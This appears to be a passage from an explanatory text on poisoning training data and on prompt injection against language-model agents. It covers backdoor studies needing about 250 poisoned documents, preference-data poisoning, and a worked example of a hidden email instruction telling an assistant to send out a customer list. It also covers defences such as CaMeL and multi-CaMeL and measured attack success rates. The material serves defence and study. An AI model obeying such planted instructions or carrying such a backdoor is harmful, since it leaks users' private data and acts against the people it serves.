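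The proof holds for any kind of model, provided that training on the same records always gives the same result. The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table shows results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of training images that can be added or removed while the predictions for at least half the test images are guaranteed to stay correct.

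| Data | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |

Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, $k/2$, but on CIFAR-10 the models become so inaccurate that their votes are too close to certify much. Nine images are also a tiny share of the 50,000-image training set.

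The certificate sacrifices much less accuracy if the adversary can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02%, and the predictions for half the test images were certified to withstand 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each record to train several models. There may be little room for larger improvements. If a model needs $n$ of the $N$ records to be accurate, there can be at most $N/n$ models, and the vote can withstand at most $N/(2n)$ changes. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if the conjecture is true and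 the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

### A fixed number of documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the partition-and-vote defence also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

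Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not.

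Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

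This differs from the median, which an adversary can move far only by controlling a large share of the records. A likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so more clean text adds little evidence against the false association. The shop would have the same problem if its forecast used a promotion code that appeared in only five records, all of them false, because a million records without the code would not correct the forecast for it.

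The results cover a narrow set of behaviours: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and, in fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests. More complex behaviour may need more examples. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading systems, so assuming that the number stays constant for those systems is an extrapolation.

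### Corrupted rewards

In reinforcement learning, an adversary can corrupt the rewards instead of the inputs. The workshop's machine earns 1 in each period of fast running, so running fast is worth 6.90, compared with 6.0 for running slowly. Suppose the workshop estimates this reward by averaging over 100 periods of fast running, and someone replaces one of the recorded rewards with −13. The average falls to 0.86 and the estimated value of running fast falls to 5.93, so the workshop switches to running slowly.

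If the workshop rejects rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, the adversary needs 14 false zeros to get the same result. If it uses the median reward, the adversary needs about 50. But the median would be useless for a task that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, because it would be zero no matter how valuable the successes were.

Planning also magnifies small errors. If every reward is wrong by $\delta$ in the same direction, the value of a policy is wrong by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That is $10\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $100\delta$ when it is 0.99.

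Pessimism protects against missing records but not false ones. The shop preferred coupon A, whose lower estimate was 11 euros, because it had only four records of coupon B. If someone adds 22 false records of B with the same average of 15 euros, B's standard error falls from 5 to 1.96 and its lower estimate rises to 11.08. The false records make B look well tested, so the shop switches to it.

A learned reward is also vulnerable because it is trained on people's recorded preferences, which an adversary can alter. Suppose people prefer one answer to another in 73 of 100 comparisons. An adversary has to reverse 24 of those 73 preferences to change the ranking. For an unusual kind of answer that appears in only five comparisons, reversing three is always enough, and optimisation may then make that kind of answer common. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers planted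 backdoors by poisoning preference data.

### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it assumes | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks, which accept only records from known sources | The sources are honest and nobody has taken them over | False entries by an authorised clerk |
| Filtering before training | False records differ from genuine ones in something the filter measures | False records that look ordinary |
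| Robust training | The number or share of false records stays below a limit | More false records than the limit allows |

Filtering also removes rare but genuine records, such as the shop's match days. It may miss an attack if no single record contains the unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without including that response in the training data. They also point out that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen an attack.

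The easiest check is often to compare the data with a second record that the adversary does not control. If a clerk enters 180 sales for a day when the shop had only 80 units, the supplier's invoices will show that the figure is impossible.

Provenance can also make robust training more useful. Suppose the system divides the data among the 101 models by the account that supplied each record, not by the record's content. All the records from one account then go to the same model, so 19 hostile accounts cannot overturn a vote of 70 to 31, even if each supplies thousands of false records. The guarantee holds only if the system can stop one person from opening 20 accounts.

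## Language-model agents that read untrusted text

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still mislead a system through the text it reads while it works. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that search a mailbox, send email or make payments. Given a request, it uses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, until the task is finished. Strangers may have written some of the text in those results.

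Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a report on safety tests) for Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results that an agent processes. Many researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for users' attempts to override a developer's rules.

Injection is possible because the model receives instructions and data, such as the owner's request and a stranger's email, as one sequence of text. Developers can mark which part is which, but the model learns to treat the parts differently only from examples and can make mistakes. The name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

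### Following one email

Suppose the shop's owner asks her assistant to summarise today's emails from suppliers and send the summary to Julie, her accountant. One email contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. The attacker can write any email he likes but has no other access. The designer could stop the harm at several points:

| What happens | What could stop it |
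|---|---|
| The email reaches the assistant | A filter removes the hidden text |
| The model reads the email | Training has taught the model to ignore instructions in emails |
| The assistant chooses its next action | A plan made before reading has no step that opens the customer list |
| The assistant tries to send the list | A rule forbids sending customer data to unknown addresses |
| The message is ready to go | The owner reads it and refuses |

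The owner could also give the assistant fewer powers. Anthropic warns that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. An assistant without an email tool could not send the list to anyone, though it could still give the owner a false summary.

### Training and filtering

In instruction-priority training, developers give the model examples in which sources of different authority conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. The developer's rules rank above the user's requests, and text from tools ranks below both. OpenAI combines this with adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for this test, so the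 attacks probably resembled those in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

Training leaves most of an agent's functions intact, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist manipulation. Input filters have the same weakness, because most of them are also language models, although an attacker must then deceive two models instead of one. A filter can also block honest text, since a supplier who writes "please send the signed contract to our office" is giving an instruction too.

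*CT0* (2026) measured how much filters reduce task completion, using simulated office, banking, travel and messaging jobs from AgentDojo. Without a filter, the agent completed 23 of 32 tasks when nobody attacked, and two fixed attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 runs. One filter cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2 and reduced completed tasks only to 22.

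Testing a filter only against fixed attacks can overstate how well it works, and researchers have broken many published defences with attacks adapted to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, which was more often than the fixed attack succeeded with no filter.

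### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits what an injection can do even if the model that reads the email obeys it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which would handle the owner's request as follows.

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program:

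```
emails  = read_email(sender="suppliers", date="today")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="Julie", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails and the summary in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A separate quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so the hidden text can change the summary but cannot make this model send anything.
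4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from a value inherits these labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules. It might refuse to send private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on a computer. A sandbox that allows email lets a plausible message carry sensitive data out, while CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from.

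*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler designs for narrower jobs. An action selector translates a request into one of a few fixed commands and never reads the command's results. Another design uses a separate model for each document and lets it return only yes or no. If the owner asked which emails contain invoices, a hostile email could cause the model reading it to include it wrongly, but could not affect the answer for any other email.

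### What the guarantee covers

Write $u$ for the trusted request and tool descriptions, and $d$ for the untrusted text. The planning model turns $u$ into a program $p_u$ without seeing $d$, so every sequence of tool calls that the agent can make belongs to the set

$$\{\,p_u(d):\ d\text{ is any text}\,\}.$$

The attacker chooses $d$ but cannot add to this set. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. As a certificate, it holds for every possible email because it does not depend on how the models respond to the text, whereas certificates for classifiers hold only for limited changes to the input.

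The certificate limits the agent's actions but does not guarantee that its answers are true. The hidden text could make the quarantined model write in its summary that a supplier has a new bank account. The data rules would let the summary through because Julie is allowed to read it, and she might then pay the attacker.

An attacker can also choose between actions the plan already contains. If the owner asks the assistant to pay an invoice if the supplier's email calls it overdue and to file it otherwise, whoever writes the email decides whether the assistant pays. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity. CaMeL also treats the whole request as trusted, including any text the owner has pasted from a website.

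The software may not enforce the data rules perfectly. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a dispute. If none does, the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this criticism to Garby and colleagues and say their own extension of CaMeL has the same flaw.

### When agents give each other instructions

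Their main finding is that the guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system of three agents protected by CaMeL, in which one reads a database, another sends messages, and a coordinator assigns their tasks. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. That agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

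The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The messaging agent can still send the summary, but its planning model never receives the text.

They tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. AgentDojo matches users' tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The table gives percentages, and its attack columns cover 949 attacked runs for each model and set-up.

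| Model | Tasks completed, no attack or CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents exploited the weakness between agents. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for these attacks, but the argument from multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence than the test results.

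A low attack success rate without CaMeL can have other causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed few honest tasks, so it may also have failed at the attackers' tasks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification.

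### How many attempts the attacker gets

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo, but Anthropic reports that attackers had a 20.8% chance of success against it within 15 attempts on a harder benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. That benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

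OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, but it used a different set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set, so the two companies' figures do not give a fair comparison of Astra with Opus 5.

Even a success rate of 0.2% matters if an attacker can send the same email to 10,000 assistants, because about 20 would follow its instructions. An attacker who can practise on one target is also more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, and the chance of a breach rose to 78.6% by the 200th.

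Anthropic tested Opus 5 with many attempts per scenario. The safeguards in the table are probes that check tool results for injections. In the browser tests, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
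| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

If every coding attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of succeeding, 200 attempts per scenario would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke only 13, so the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. The attacking program had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, and one that practised against Opus 5 might do better. In the browser tests, attacks broke none of the 129 scenarios, which is compatible with up to 2.3% of similar scenarios being breakable in ten attempts.

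### Lost functions and tired users

CaMeL's planning model has to plan every step before the agent reads anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this requirement caused most failures on benign tasks. If an email shows that another document is needed, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that case.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. Better planning models may reduce these losses further, but they cannot eliminate them for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the action depends on the untrusted text. Such requests are also the most dangerous without CaMeL.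 In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the request specified everything.

Asking the user to approve each action lets the assistant keep more functions but takes up the user's time. If the assistant sends 40 emails a day, checking each for half a minute takes 20 minutes. After thousands of harmless messages, the user may approve a harmful one without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about this overload and note that checking a message is much harder through a voice interface than on a screen. They suggest that tracking where data came from could make approvals more efficient. With such tracking, the assistant might ask only when private data is about to go to a new address.

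OpenAI instead trains its models to follow a policy on when to ask for approval. In simulated workplaces, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests used ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so they do not show how well the policy works against injections. The model also decides when the policy applies, and an injection might influence that decision.

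### Layers or limits

Anthropic argues for layered defenses. Its probes check incoming data and its classifier checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get through, but if both missed the same attacks, 10% would. The browser results suggest that the combination works well. The coding results are mixed. The probes cut successful attempts by two thirds for Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Claude Mythos 5.

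Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for architectural limits that make it impossible for untrusted text an agent has read to trigger a harmful action. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. The newest models have much lower attack rates than those of 2025, which weakens the practical case for giving up functions in low-stakes work, but the rates are not zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

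A designer can use both approaches, because CaMeL works with any underlying model, including one trained to resist injections. The shop's owner could let a well-trained, filtered agent search and summarise freely as long as it couldn't send anything out. She could require a fixed plan and data rules for tasks that involve payments or customer data. Julie should still phone the supplier before paying into a new bank account, since none of these defences checks whether the claims in an email are true.
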